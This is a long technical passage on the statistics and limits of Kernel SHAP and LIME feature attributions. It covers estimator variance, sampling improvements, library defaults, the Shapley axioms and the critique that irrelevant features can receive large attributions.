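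One explanation comes from *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shows that in large samples the common estimators differ only in how they draw coalitions and which surrogate they use, openly or implicitly. The leading error is a variance divided by the number of draws, and that variance depends on what the surrogate fails to predict. The unbiased version in effect uses a surrogate that is always zero, so the whole of each coalition's value adds to the noise, whereas in the original version only the errors of the additive fit do. Liu and colleagues also prove that this description becomes accurate once the number of draws is somewhat larger than the number of features, by a factor that grows only with powers of the logarithm, which is a practical budget for users.

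Covert and Lee had conjectured that the original estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved it. For n independent draws, they show that

$$\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(\hat\phi_n-\phi\bigr)\;\to\;\mathcal N\bigl(0,\;J^{-1} I J^{-1}\bigr)$$

The errors approach a normal distribution whose covariance can be calculated from two matrices, J and I. J depends only on which features occur together in the draws, while I also depends on the surrogate's squared errors. In the fever and cough example, J is 1 and I is 16, which again gives a standard deviation of 4/√n.

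Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula on a game with four players, with 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The formula predicted the scatter accurately even at 256. The test checks the theory but isn't a realistic use, because four features have only 14 partial coalitions and KernelExplainer would evaluate all of them.

The original estimator is technically not unbiased, because its average is undefined. The draws may contain too few different coalitions to determine the attributions, for instance the same coalition n times, and the regression then has no unique solution. With two thousand draws and a few dozen features this practically never happens, and we cannot infer from this case how large the bias is when a solution exists. The measurements by Covert and Lee are more useful for estimating that bias.

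The formula can be used to estimate the error from a single run. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features by default. With more features, it keeps sampling until the standard errors are small enough, according to ModelOriented's manual for the package. KernelExplainer uses a fixed number of samples and returns only the attributions, so users have to run it again to see how much the attributions vary.

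### Drawing coalitions in pairs

A simple improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the coalition replaces. In the fever and cough example, a single pair makes p equal to 1/2, and the attributions are exact.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove the general rule that if a model's coalition values contain no interactions among three or more features, paired draws give exact Shapley values as soon as they determine a unique set of attributions. For 30 features, 29 suitable coalitions and their complements are enough. An interaction between two features contributes to a coalition's value only if both are present, and subtracting the complement's value turns the interaction into a sum of separate effects.

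Fumagalli and colleagues extend the result by showing that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts of the value function separately. The even part, which doesn't affect the Shapley values, therefore no longer adds noise.

Interactions among three features still cause errors. Suppose a model returns 12 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, so each condition has a Shapley value of 4. If the sample contains only "first condition alone", "second condition alone" and their complements, the model returns 0 for all four, and the regression gives the first two conditions 6 each and the third 0. The attributions become 4 each only when "third condition alone" and its complement are added.

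KernelExplainer already pairs most of its random draws with their complements. In Covert and Lee's tests, pairing helped both versions, and the original version with pairing had almost no bias or variance left after 256 coalitions.

Noise from an interaction can also affect the estimates for features that take no part in it. Mayer and Wüthrich built a game with five players in which the first two do not interact with the other three. The first player's exact value is −0.815, but Kernel SHAP with 100 pairs estimated −0.859. An alternative method, Permutation SHAP, averages the features' contributions over random orders. With one order and its reverse, it gave exact values for the first two players but badly wrong values for the others, such as 1.48 instead of 0.60 for the fourth.

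Neither Permutation SHAP nor Kernel SHAP is better overall. In a game with ten players, Permutation SHAP had less variance per draw, but each of its draws requires 20 coalition values, while a pair of coalitions in Kernel SHAP requires two. After adjusting for this difference, Mayer and Wüthrich preferred Kernel SHAP.

### Leverage scores and better surrogates

Leverage SHAP, another improvement, draws coalitions according to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single data point can pull a fitted regression towards itself. In Kernel SHAP's regression, a coalition's score is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions of the same size, so Leverage SHAP is equally likely to draw each size. With 30 features, 7% of its draws keep only one feature or replace only one, compared with 26% when drawing in proportion to the Shapley kernel. The regression then corrects its weights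 for the changed probabilities, and with all coalitions it would still return the Shapley values.

A different approach, regression adjustment, learns a better surrogate than a plain sum. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, rely on the fact that Shapley values are linear in the coalition values. For any surrogate f,

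$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

Their method fits a surrogate f to the sampled coalitions and calculates f's Shapley values exactly. It then uses samples to estimate only the second term, the Shapley values of f's errors. If f is accurate, that term is small and so is its noise. Because a fast algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values for trees, f can be a set of decision trees, which can reproduce interactions.

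The method splits the sample of coalitions into ten parts and corrects each fit of f on the part left out of that fit, which makes the estimate unbiased. If it corrected f on the same coalitions used to fit it, the errors would look too small.

Witter and colleagues compared five estimators on eight datasets, giving each one 40 coalitions per feature. For Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP they used the shap library itself. They measured the squared distance between estimated and true attributions relative to the squared size of the true ones. The last column is the square root of that figure, which is easier to interpret:

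| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Regression adjustment, linear | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Regression adjustment, trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Adjustment with trees had 6.5 times less squared error than Kernel SHAP. The gain was about 90-fold on the census data but only about 1.2-fold on the real estate data, where every method was almost exact. With few coalitions, the trees did worse than Kernel SHAP because they had too little data to learn from. For the datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was a random forest, which probably favours a surrogate made of trees. But the census model was a neural network, so this cannot account for the whole gain.

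OddSHAP, the estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues that fits only the odd part, had the best average rank among eleven estimators on eight problems with 14 to 101 features. With about 100 coalitions per feature, it had the lowest error on four of the eight. Its squared error was nearly 700 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP on a real estate problem, but 1.7 times lower on a text classifier, where regression adjustment did better than both. Liu and colleagues propose another estimator, EASE, which uses a first batch of coalitions to decide how to draw the second. They report lower errors than existing estimators at equal budgets.

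The main benefit is reaching the same accuracy with a fraction of the coalitions, which can matter a lot when each run of the model is slow. But for a fast model with 15 features, Kernel SHAP's sampling error is probably already a minor problem, and all of these estimators approximate the same Shapley values of the same value function.

### Seed noise and the study of binned ages

Comparing two explanations requires knowing how much they would differ by chance. Patel used this seed noise as a yardstick in an experiment on the census data. He trained a random forest of 200 trees on 12 features, including age in years, and kept it fixed. He then added a step before the forest that replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, which either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone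 under 41.3 counted as 29.2 years old.

Patel explained the same 120 people in every condition. Each KernelExplainer run used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, and he repeated it with three seeds. Each LIME run used 5,000 perturbed samples, and he repeated it with five. To measure seed noise, he compared the runs on the original ages with one another. The table shows the median change in age's attribution after binning, divided by the same explainer's seed noise:

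| Bins for age | KernelExplainer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelExplainer's change exceeded its seed noise in all six conditions, and LIME's did in two. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the explanation's total size, only one LIME condition remained above the noise. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs. Without the comparison to seed noise, a reader would have thought binning caused all twelve changes.

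The forest's predictions hardly changed. At most 5.8% of people changed predicted class, and the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet in each condition, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class while KernelExplainer's attribution for age moved by more than 95% of its seed noise. The order of the features was stable, and the top three typically stayed the same. Binning therefore matters much more to someone who reads the size of an attribution, such as an applicant who wants to know how much her age counted, than to someone who only looks at which features come first.

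If KernelExplainer gives a different attribution once ages are binned, that may be correct rather than an overreaction. Patel proves that explaining the forest with the binning step is the same as binning the explained person and the background rows first and then explaining the original forest. This holds because splicing copies each age unchanged, so rounding before or after splicing gives the same result. A 40-year-old whom the forest treats as 29 is therefore a different input. The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, which draws unrounded ages and fits a straight line through the steps that binning creates. That may smooth away part of the effect.

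LIME's weaker response may have other causes. KernelExplainer's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so any change in the prediction has to show up in some attribution, but LIME's intercept can absorb such a change. LIME's greater noise may also hide an effect of similar size. Patel's design cannot separate these possible causes.

Binning may have had an effect even where the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seeds before and after binning, so both explanations share their random draws, whereas the seed noise comes from different seeds. A ratio of 0.06 shows only that binning changed LIME's attribution far less than a new seed would.

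The comparison of consistency also depends on how many rows each method runs through the model. KernelExplainer ran the forest on 60,000 rows per explanation, twelve times as many as LIME. If LIME's noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, using as many rows as KernelExplainer would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5, which would account for most or all of the difference Patel found. Patel says that his result describes two sets of settings. It also covers only one feature of one dataset, one type of model and 120 people.

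In a larger study, by contrast, explanations changed less with LIME than with Kernel SHAP. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, applied Captum's versions of both methods to 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They slightly changed each explained instance 20 times and measured how much the explanation changed. They then grouped the models by accuracy, and the average change per group ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for LIME and from 0.89 to 1.46 for Kernel SHAP.

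The small number of samples is a likely reason here too. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, although their datasets averaged 93 features before they split categories into separate columns. Patel used 1,500 coalitions for 12 features. With 200 samples and 1,776 features, the regression cannot determine the attributions. The measure also doesn't separate the effect of the changed input from seed noise, so if Captum drew new coalitions for every altered input, much of the instability could be noise. The two studies don't establish that either method is more stable in general.

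An explanation can vary little between seeds and still be wrong. With up to 11 features, KernelExplainer's results do not vary between seeds at all, whatever the samples look like. Fixing the seed also gives the same numbers every time, but it only hides the variation.

### Ten features by default

Some default settings cause errors that remain however large the sampling budget is. Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has by default selected ten features before its final regression and given all others an attribution of exactly zero. Like LIME's limit of K components, this default assumes that only a few features matter, here at most ten.

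Suppose a model prices flats by adding up 30 independent effects. Compared with the background, ten features of a flat add 3,000 euros each and the other twenty add 1,000 each, a total of 50,000 euros. If the selection keeps the ten largest, the result is:

| Features | Shapley value of each | Attribution with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Ten large effects | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Twenty small effects | 1,000 | 0 |
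| *Total of all 30* | *50,000* | *50,000* |

The twenty small features account for 40% of the difference and vanish from the explanation. Their 20,000 euros do not vanish, because the attributions still have to add up to the prediction. For an additive model in which feature j contributes c_j, and with K for the set of features kept, the complete regression gives

$$\hat\phi_i=c_i+\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j\notin K}c_j\qquad\text{for } i\in K$$

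As in the proof of Theorem 2, the best fit gets the differences between the kept features right, so it must divide the dropped features' total contribution equally among the kept ones.

If the twenty small features instead lowered the price by 1,000 euros each, the total would be 10,000 euros. The ten large features would then get 1,000 each, a third of their real effect. Checking that the attributions add up would not reveal the error in either case. Sampling more coalitions would not help either, because the formula already assumes all billion of them.

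LIME's limit distorts the weights of the remaining features less. LIME doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed total, and when the samples switch components on and off independently, the intercept can absorb the average effect of the components that LIME leaves out.

The new default also applies when there is no sampling error. With 11 features, KernelExplainer evaluates every coalition but still drops one feature, so the output is generally not the exact Shapley values. The older default selected features only if the budget covered less than 20% of the coalitions, which happened with 14 or more features under the standard budget. It then used AIC, which weighs the quality of the fit against the number of features. Patel describes AIC as the library's default, but the version he used, 0.54.1, would by default have kept ten of his 12 features. His results are unaffected because he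 had switched the selection off.

Feature selection helps when a model depends on only a few features and the explainer can evaluate only a few coalitions, because dropping the irrelevant features removes a lot of noise. Lundberg and Lee explained such a model, a sparse tree that used 3 of 100 features. In the example with 30 features, the default 2,108 coalitions are ample for a regression with 29 unknowns, and selection only adds bias. The user can turn it off by setting l1_reg to 0.

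### Other defaults

Using LIME's default quartile bins for tabular data means assuming that differences within a quartile don't matter. If flats of 66 and 89 square metres are in the same quartile, and their other features also fall in the same bins, they get the same attribution for area given enough samples. This holds even if the model adds a surcharge from 80 square metres upwards.

LIME bins numerical features by default, which would have spoiled Patel's experiment because LIME would have binned the ages before he did. He turned binning off for the main comparison and ran the default separately. Without binning, a numerical feature's coefficient is the change in output per standard deviation of the feature, rather than a comparison between one range of values and the rest. Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ just because one user kept the default.

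Programs that implement Kernel SHAP also disagree about how many coalitions are enough:

| Program | Default number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| KernelExplainer in shap | 2M + 2,048, or all if there are fewer |
| Alibi, Seldon's package | 2M + 2,048 |
| Xplique | 800 |
| Captum | 25 |
| kernelshap for R | All up to 8 features, then until the standard errors are small |

The default number of samples in Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, comes from deel-ai's *Kernel Shap*. Seldon encourages users to experiment with the number of samples until they balance accuracy and running time.

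Captum's code sets the default number of sampled coalitions to 25, but the parameter's description gives 50. Its own example uses 200 for an input with 16 features. With 30 features, 25 coalitions cannot determine 29 unknowns, so many different explanations fit the sample equally well. Even in the small fever and cough example, 25 independent draws give fever's attribution a standard deviation of 0.8 around its true value of 1, and in about 11% of runs fever would appear to lower the score.

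## What the Shapley axioms and the usual checks can show

Sampling more coalitions brings KernelExplainer's attributions closer to the exact Shapley values, which helps only if those values measure what the user wants to know. Lundberg and Lee recommend Shapley values, arguing that no other additive explanation has all three of the properties they consider desirable. If that argument covered every part of the explanation, Shapley theory would free KernelExplainer from the problems it shares with LIME.

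### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee also derive the Shapley kernel from the three properties, which are local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy makes the attributions add up to the right total. Missingness applies only to components absent from the explained instance, such as a word that the text does not contain, and not to the features that KernelExplainer replaces during the calculation. A complete table row has a value for every feature, so missingness does not restrict its explanation.

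Consistency means that if the model changes and none of a feature's contributions falls, the feature's attribution cannot fall either. Suppose the sickness model changes so that a patient with both symptoms scores 4 instead of 2. Fever now lowers a coughing patient's score by 1 instead of 3, and still adds 5 when it is the only symptom, so its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2.

Lundberg and Lee conclude in their Theorem 1 that only the Shapley values have all three properties. They build on a 1985 proof by Young, which also uses symmetry, meaning that two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal attributions. The theorem needs this property too, although Lundberg and Lee call it redundant. For example, one rule always adds the features in the same order, say fever before cough, and credits each with the change it makes. Fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. These add up to 2,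 and neither can fall when that symptom's contributions rise. The rule therefore has all three properties, but it does not return Shapley values. The theorem holds once symmetry is added and the intercept equals the value of the empty coalition.

LIME can satisfy consistency and symmetry without satisfying local accuracy. Suppose it uses every coalition without a penalty, and its kernel multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for each feature removed. Each coefficient is then a weighted average of the feature's contributions, and averages of this kind are consistent and symmetric. With a factor of 1/2, fever gets two thirds of −3 plus one third of 5, which is −1/3. This version of LIME isn't locally accurate, since its surrogate predicts 2.89 for a patient whose score is 2. The LIME package also selects features and shrinks coefficients, so it doesn't guarantee consistency either.

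### A different unique answer for each replacement rule

Lundberg and Lee state their theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", which means a fixed rule for turning coalitions into model inputs. In the example of the two features that are always equal, let c = 4, so that the model returns 5 for the impossible row (1,0). Three rules for filling in missing features lead to three explanations of the same prediction:

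| Source of the missing values | First feature | Second feature | Difference explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both real rows, regardless of the values kept | 3/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Only the row (0,0) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Real rows that match the values kept | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three explanations have every property in the theorem, and each is the only explanation that does under its own rule. Any list of attributions with the right total consists of the Shapley values of some value function, such as the one where v(S) is the intercept plus the listed attributions of the features in S. The properties therefore can't rule out any such list until someone has chosen the value function. They determine how to divide the credit, but they can't show whether the coalition values describe how the model uses real inputs.

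Consistency can require the explanation to reflect changes in the model that don't affect its output for any real input. Raising c from 0 to 4 leaves the outputs for both real rows unchanged. But it raises the first feature's contribution to the empty coalition from 1/2 to 5/2, which raises its attribution from 1/2 to 3/2.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also lists the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for models that give the same output on every possible input. KernelExplainer meets it when the coalitions and background rows are the same, because it uses only the model's outputs. The axiom does not apply to the models with c = 0 and c = 4, because their outputs differ on some inputs.

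### The user studies of 2017

Lundberg and Lee also tested the theorem on people. Besides the 30 who divided the sickness score, 52 people divided the $5 quiz winnings among the three men. Lundberg and Lee report that the answers in both studies agreed best with SHAP. They assume that a good explanation agrees with the one given by people who understand the model. Their chart shows the most common answer in each study, but not how many people gave it.

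Neither question distinguishes the Shapley value well from simpler rules. The two symptoms have identical roles, so anyone who splits the score of 2 equally gets the Shapley values of 1 and 1. In the quiz, dividing the money in proportion to correct answers gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which round to the Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0. Asking people to divide a total also makes their answers satisfy local accuracy, which LIME doesn't have.

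The problem of missing features also doesn't arise in either story, because a patient can really have no cough and a man can stay out of a quiz. The participants never had to judge an impossible input or decide what should replace an unknown value, so the studies did not test the replacement rule.

### Irrelevant features with the largest attributions

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They judge Shapley values against abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

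*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes an abductive explanation as the answer to a "Why?" question and a contrastive explanation as the answer to a "Why not?" question. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. The same features occur in both kinds of explanation, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change a prediction.

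*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four yes-or-no features. It works like a warning light that comes on if its power is on and exactly one of three valves is closed. In the explained instance, the power is on, all three valves are open and the light is off. The open valves guarantee that the light is off, with or without power. They form the only abductive explanation, and the power is irrelevant.

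The value of a coalition is the average output over all combinations of the missing features, with every combination equally likely:

| Open valves kept | Value without the power | Value with the power | Contribution of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows count equally, so the power's Shapley value is their average, 11/64 or about +0.17. The attributions must add up to −3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each valve, so the power has the largest attribution even though it is irrelevant.

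None of the earlier problems explains this result. Every combination is possible and the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree. With the 16 combinations as background rows, KernelExplainer evaluates every coalition and returns exactly these numbers. LIME with equal weights also ranks the power first, giving it 0.375 and each valve 0.125. As LIME's kernel narrows, however, its attributions approach the effects of changing one feature at a time, which are 0 for the power and −1 for each valve. A narrow kernel is therefore more useful to the user here than the Shapley kernel.

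Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features, four or more, there is at least one function in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. The proof does not show how common such functions are. With nine valves, the power's attribution is about +0.099 and each valve's is −0.012.

In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features, with 16 instances each. In 99.67% of the functions, some irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for at least one instance. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one instance. The share of instances with such a ranking was much lower, about 10%. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in only about 1,500 of the more than one million instances.

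They also trained simple decision trees on six datasets with 6 to 10 yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of instances, depending on the dataset. So the problem isn't limited to specially constructed functions. However, these trees are far smaller than the models that usually need an explainer, and the calculations assume that all inputs are equally likely.

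In the same experiment, the shap library reproduced the exact order of the features for only 3.5% of 3,200 predictions. With so few features, KernelExplainer uses every coalition, so missing coalitions would not explain this result for that explainer. Sampled background rows or nearly tied Shapley values could have changed the order.

### Replies and the choice of game

A defender of Shapley values can point out that the power's attribution has a positive sign because power makes the light more likely to be on. The light is off despite the power, and the attribution for that is divided among the three valves. Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions mixes evidence for the outcome with evidence against it. Huang and Marques-Silva reject the idea that a positive attribution marks a feature that could change the prediction, since switching off the power would not turn on the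 light.

The sign of an attribution does not always identify irrelevant features. In another of their examples, a model returns 1 if the first feature is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. For the instance (0,0,1), the output is 0 and only the first feature is relevant. The first feature's attribution is −0.417, but the irrelevant second feature's attribution is also negative, at −0.042.

Another reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Learning that the power is on doubles the probability of a lit warning light, from 3/16 to 3/8, for someone who knows nothing about the valves, but does not change it for someone who knows that all three are open. The Shapley value averages over such states of knowledge, while relevance concerns what is needed to guarantee the outcome. This averaging is also why Shapley values give credit to inactive features in the model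 that switches between formulas. The reply is sound, but it implies that a large attribution does not show that the prediction depends on the feature.

Relevance doesn't measure importance, because a feature that matters in one combination out of a million is as relevant as one that matters in half of them. It also depends on impossible inputs, because abductive explanations, as Huang and Marques-Silva note, implicitly treat all inputs as possible. If a model returns the first of the two features that are always equal, the second is irrelevant by their definition, even though its value guarantees the prediction just as well on real rows.

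The result with the warning light counts against averaging the model's outputs as a measure of what matters, but not against the Shapley formula or its axioms. If a coalition is instead worth 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 when it does not, the Shapley values are 1/3 for each valve and 0 for the power. Irrelevant features always get zero in such a game, because adding one never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Relevant features always get a positive value.

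Later work takes this direction. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) treats the SHAP score as the Shapley value of one chosen game and proposes other Shapley-based measures to avoid the score's theoretical drawbacks. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism beyond models with yes-or-no outputs by requiring a sufficient set to keep the output similar instead of identical. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses the same notion of relevance and connects it with adversarial examples, which expose a model's brittleness.

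Changing the game makes the computation harder. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding which features are relevant is NP-complete even for one restricted class of logical circuits, so a fast general method is unlikely. A black-box explainer such as KernelExplainer can estimate an average from a sample of inputs, but it can't guarantee from a sample that a claim holds for every input, because any untested input could be an exception.

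### Attributions that add up

Users often cannot calculate the correct attributions independently, so they rely on simpler checks, such as comparing the sum of the attributions with the prediction. In the study of binned ages, Patel found that the two differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ across 3,240 KernelExplainer explanations, which is rounding error. He notes that KernelExplainer guarantees this match by construction.

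The check that attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value uses only the values of the empty and the full coalition, which come from the unmodified background rows and the explained instance. All spliced rows belong to the coalitions in between. If random numbers replaced the values of those coalitions, the regression would still return attributions with the correct total. The check can catch a programming mistake, such as comparing attributions in log-odds with a prediction in percent, but it can't reveal a problem with the spliced rows.

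### Surrogate fit

LIME's R² is more informative, because it can reveal interactions that an additive surrogate misses. But LIME calculates it with the same perturbed samples and weights that it used to fit the surrogate. A high value therefore shows that the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on those samples, whether or not such inputs exist.

In the earlier example of two equal features, one model could return the first feature and another the second. The models agree on every real row, and LIME's surrogate fits each with an R² of 1. Yet their explanations differ, because each gives all the credit to the feature its model returns.

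Patel's experiment shows that the fit can also stay the same when an attribution changes. LIME's median R² was between 0.543 and 0.545 whether the forest received exact or binned ages, but with three equal-width bins, the attribution for age changed by much more than LIME's seed noise. R² summarises the fit for all 12 features together, so a change in one coefficient may hardly affect it. The fit of individual explanations varied more than the median did.

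When Patel switched LIME's quartile bins back on, the median R² rose to about 0.62, but the surrogate now described ranges of values instead of exact ones. A user who chose settings by R² would have picked the bins for their higher score and so changed what was being explained.

### Agreement between methods

LIME and KernelExplainer share most of their premises, so they can be wrong together, and a user may be too confident in both when their explanations agree. For the two equal features, LIME with equal weights ranks them exactly as KernelExplainer does, but both rankings depend on the model's output for an impossible row. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can hide a biased model from both LIME and SHAP by exploiting its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

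Disagreement does not prove that either method has failed, as the opposite signs for fever and cough showed.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The comparison included methods other than LIME and KernelExplainer, so the median doesn't estimate how closely those two agree. Random variation between runs of one explainer can be much smaller than the disagreement between methods. In Patel's experiment, the median rank correlation between two runs of the same explainer was 0.997 for KernelExplainer and 0.944 for LIME.

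The survey also cites an impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues. According to the survey, this result shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable. That conclusion doesn't follow from the survey's summary alone, because two methods could give up the same requirement and agree. Requirements can conflict, as in the example of the two equal features, where a method can't both ignore impossible rows and give unused features zero. When two methods agree, it may only mean that their developers chose to give up the same requirement.

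Numerical scores of faithfulness can share premises with the methods they judge, too. Pereira and colleagues scored LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records how the output changes. They used two measures. Faithfulness Estimate compares the attributions with the changes in output after replacing features. Selectivity replaces the features in order of importance and follows the output. The ranges cover the averages for models grouped by accuracy, with correct and incorrect predictions kept separate:

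| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (1 is best) | Selectivity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation appears far better on the first measure but no better on the second. Pereira and colleagues suspect that it scores high on the first because the method and the measure perturb features in similar ways. Kernel SHAP's lower score may be partly due to noise from the researchers' small samples.

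Lundberg and Lee's test on handwritten digits has a similar limitation. They used the attributions to choose 20% of the pixels in images of an 8, masked those pixels to try to turn the prediction into a 3, and measured the change in log-odds over 20 images. This tests whether an explainer can find pixels whose removal affects the network, but not whether masked digits are good stand-ins for real ones.

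### Independent checks and reporting

An independent check must be able to fail when the explainer's premises are false. One such check compares real rows with each other, so it needs no spliced inputs. If, according to an explanation, a flat's area raised its predicted price, the user can compare the model's predictions for that flat and for real flats on the same floor and at the same distance but with a different area. With many features, close matches are rare, and if two features are always equal, no two real rows differ in only one of them.

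Developers can run another independent check by planting a known rule in a model, provided that the test data have the same dependence between features as the real data. They must decide beforehand what counts as a correct explanation, because even a fully known rule can have different marginal and conditional attributions. Comparing retrained models that agree on real rows does not require that decision.

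Randomisation tests are easier to pass. Pereira and colleagues describe tests that scramble a model's parameters or labels and check whether the explanations change. An explanation that stayed the same would have little to do with the model. But KernelExplainer calculates its attributions from the model's outputs, so they normally change when the model does, even if the change affects only impossible inputs.

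*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist so that readers can see which assumptions an explanation depends on. For KernelExplainer, these settings include the background rows, the number of coalitions, any feature selection and the scale of the output. Patel reports all of these and the seed noise. Another researcher can use this record to repeat the calculation with different background rows or a conditional value function and see whether the conclusion changes, although reporting the settings doesn't make the attributions correct.
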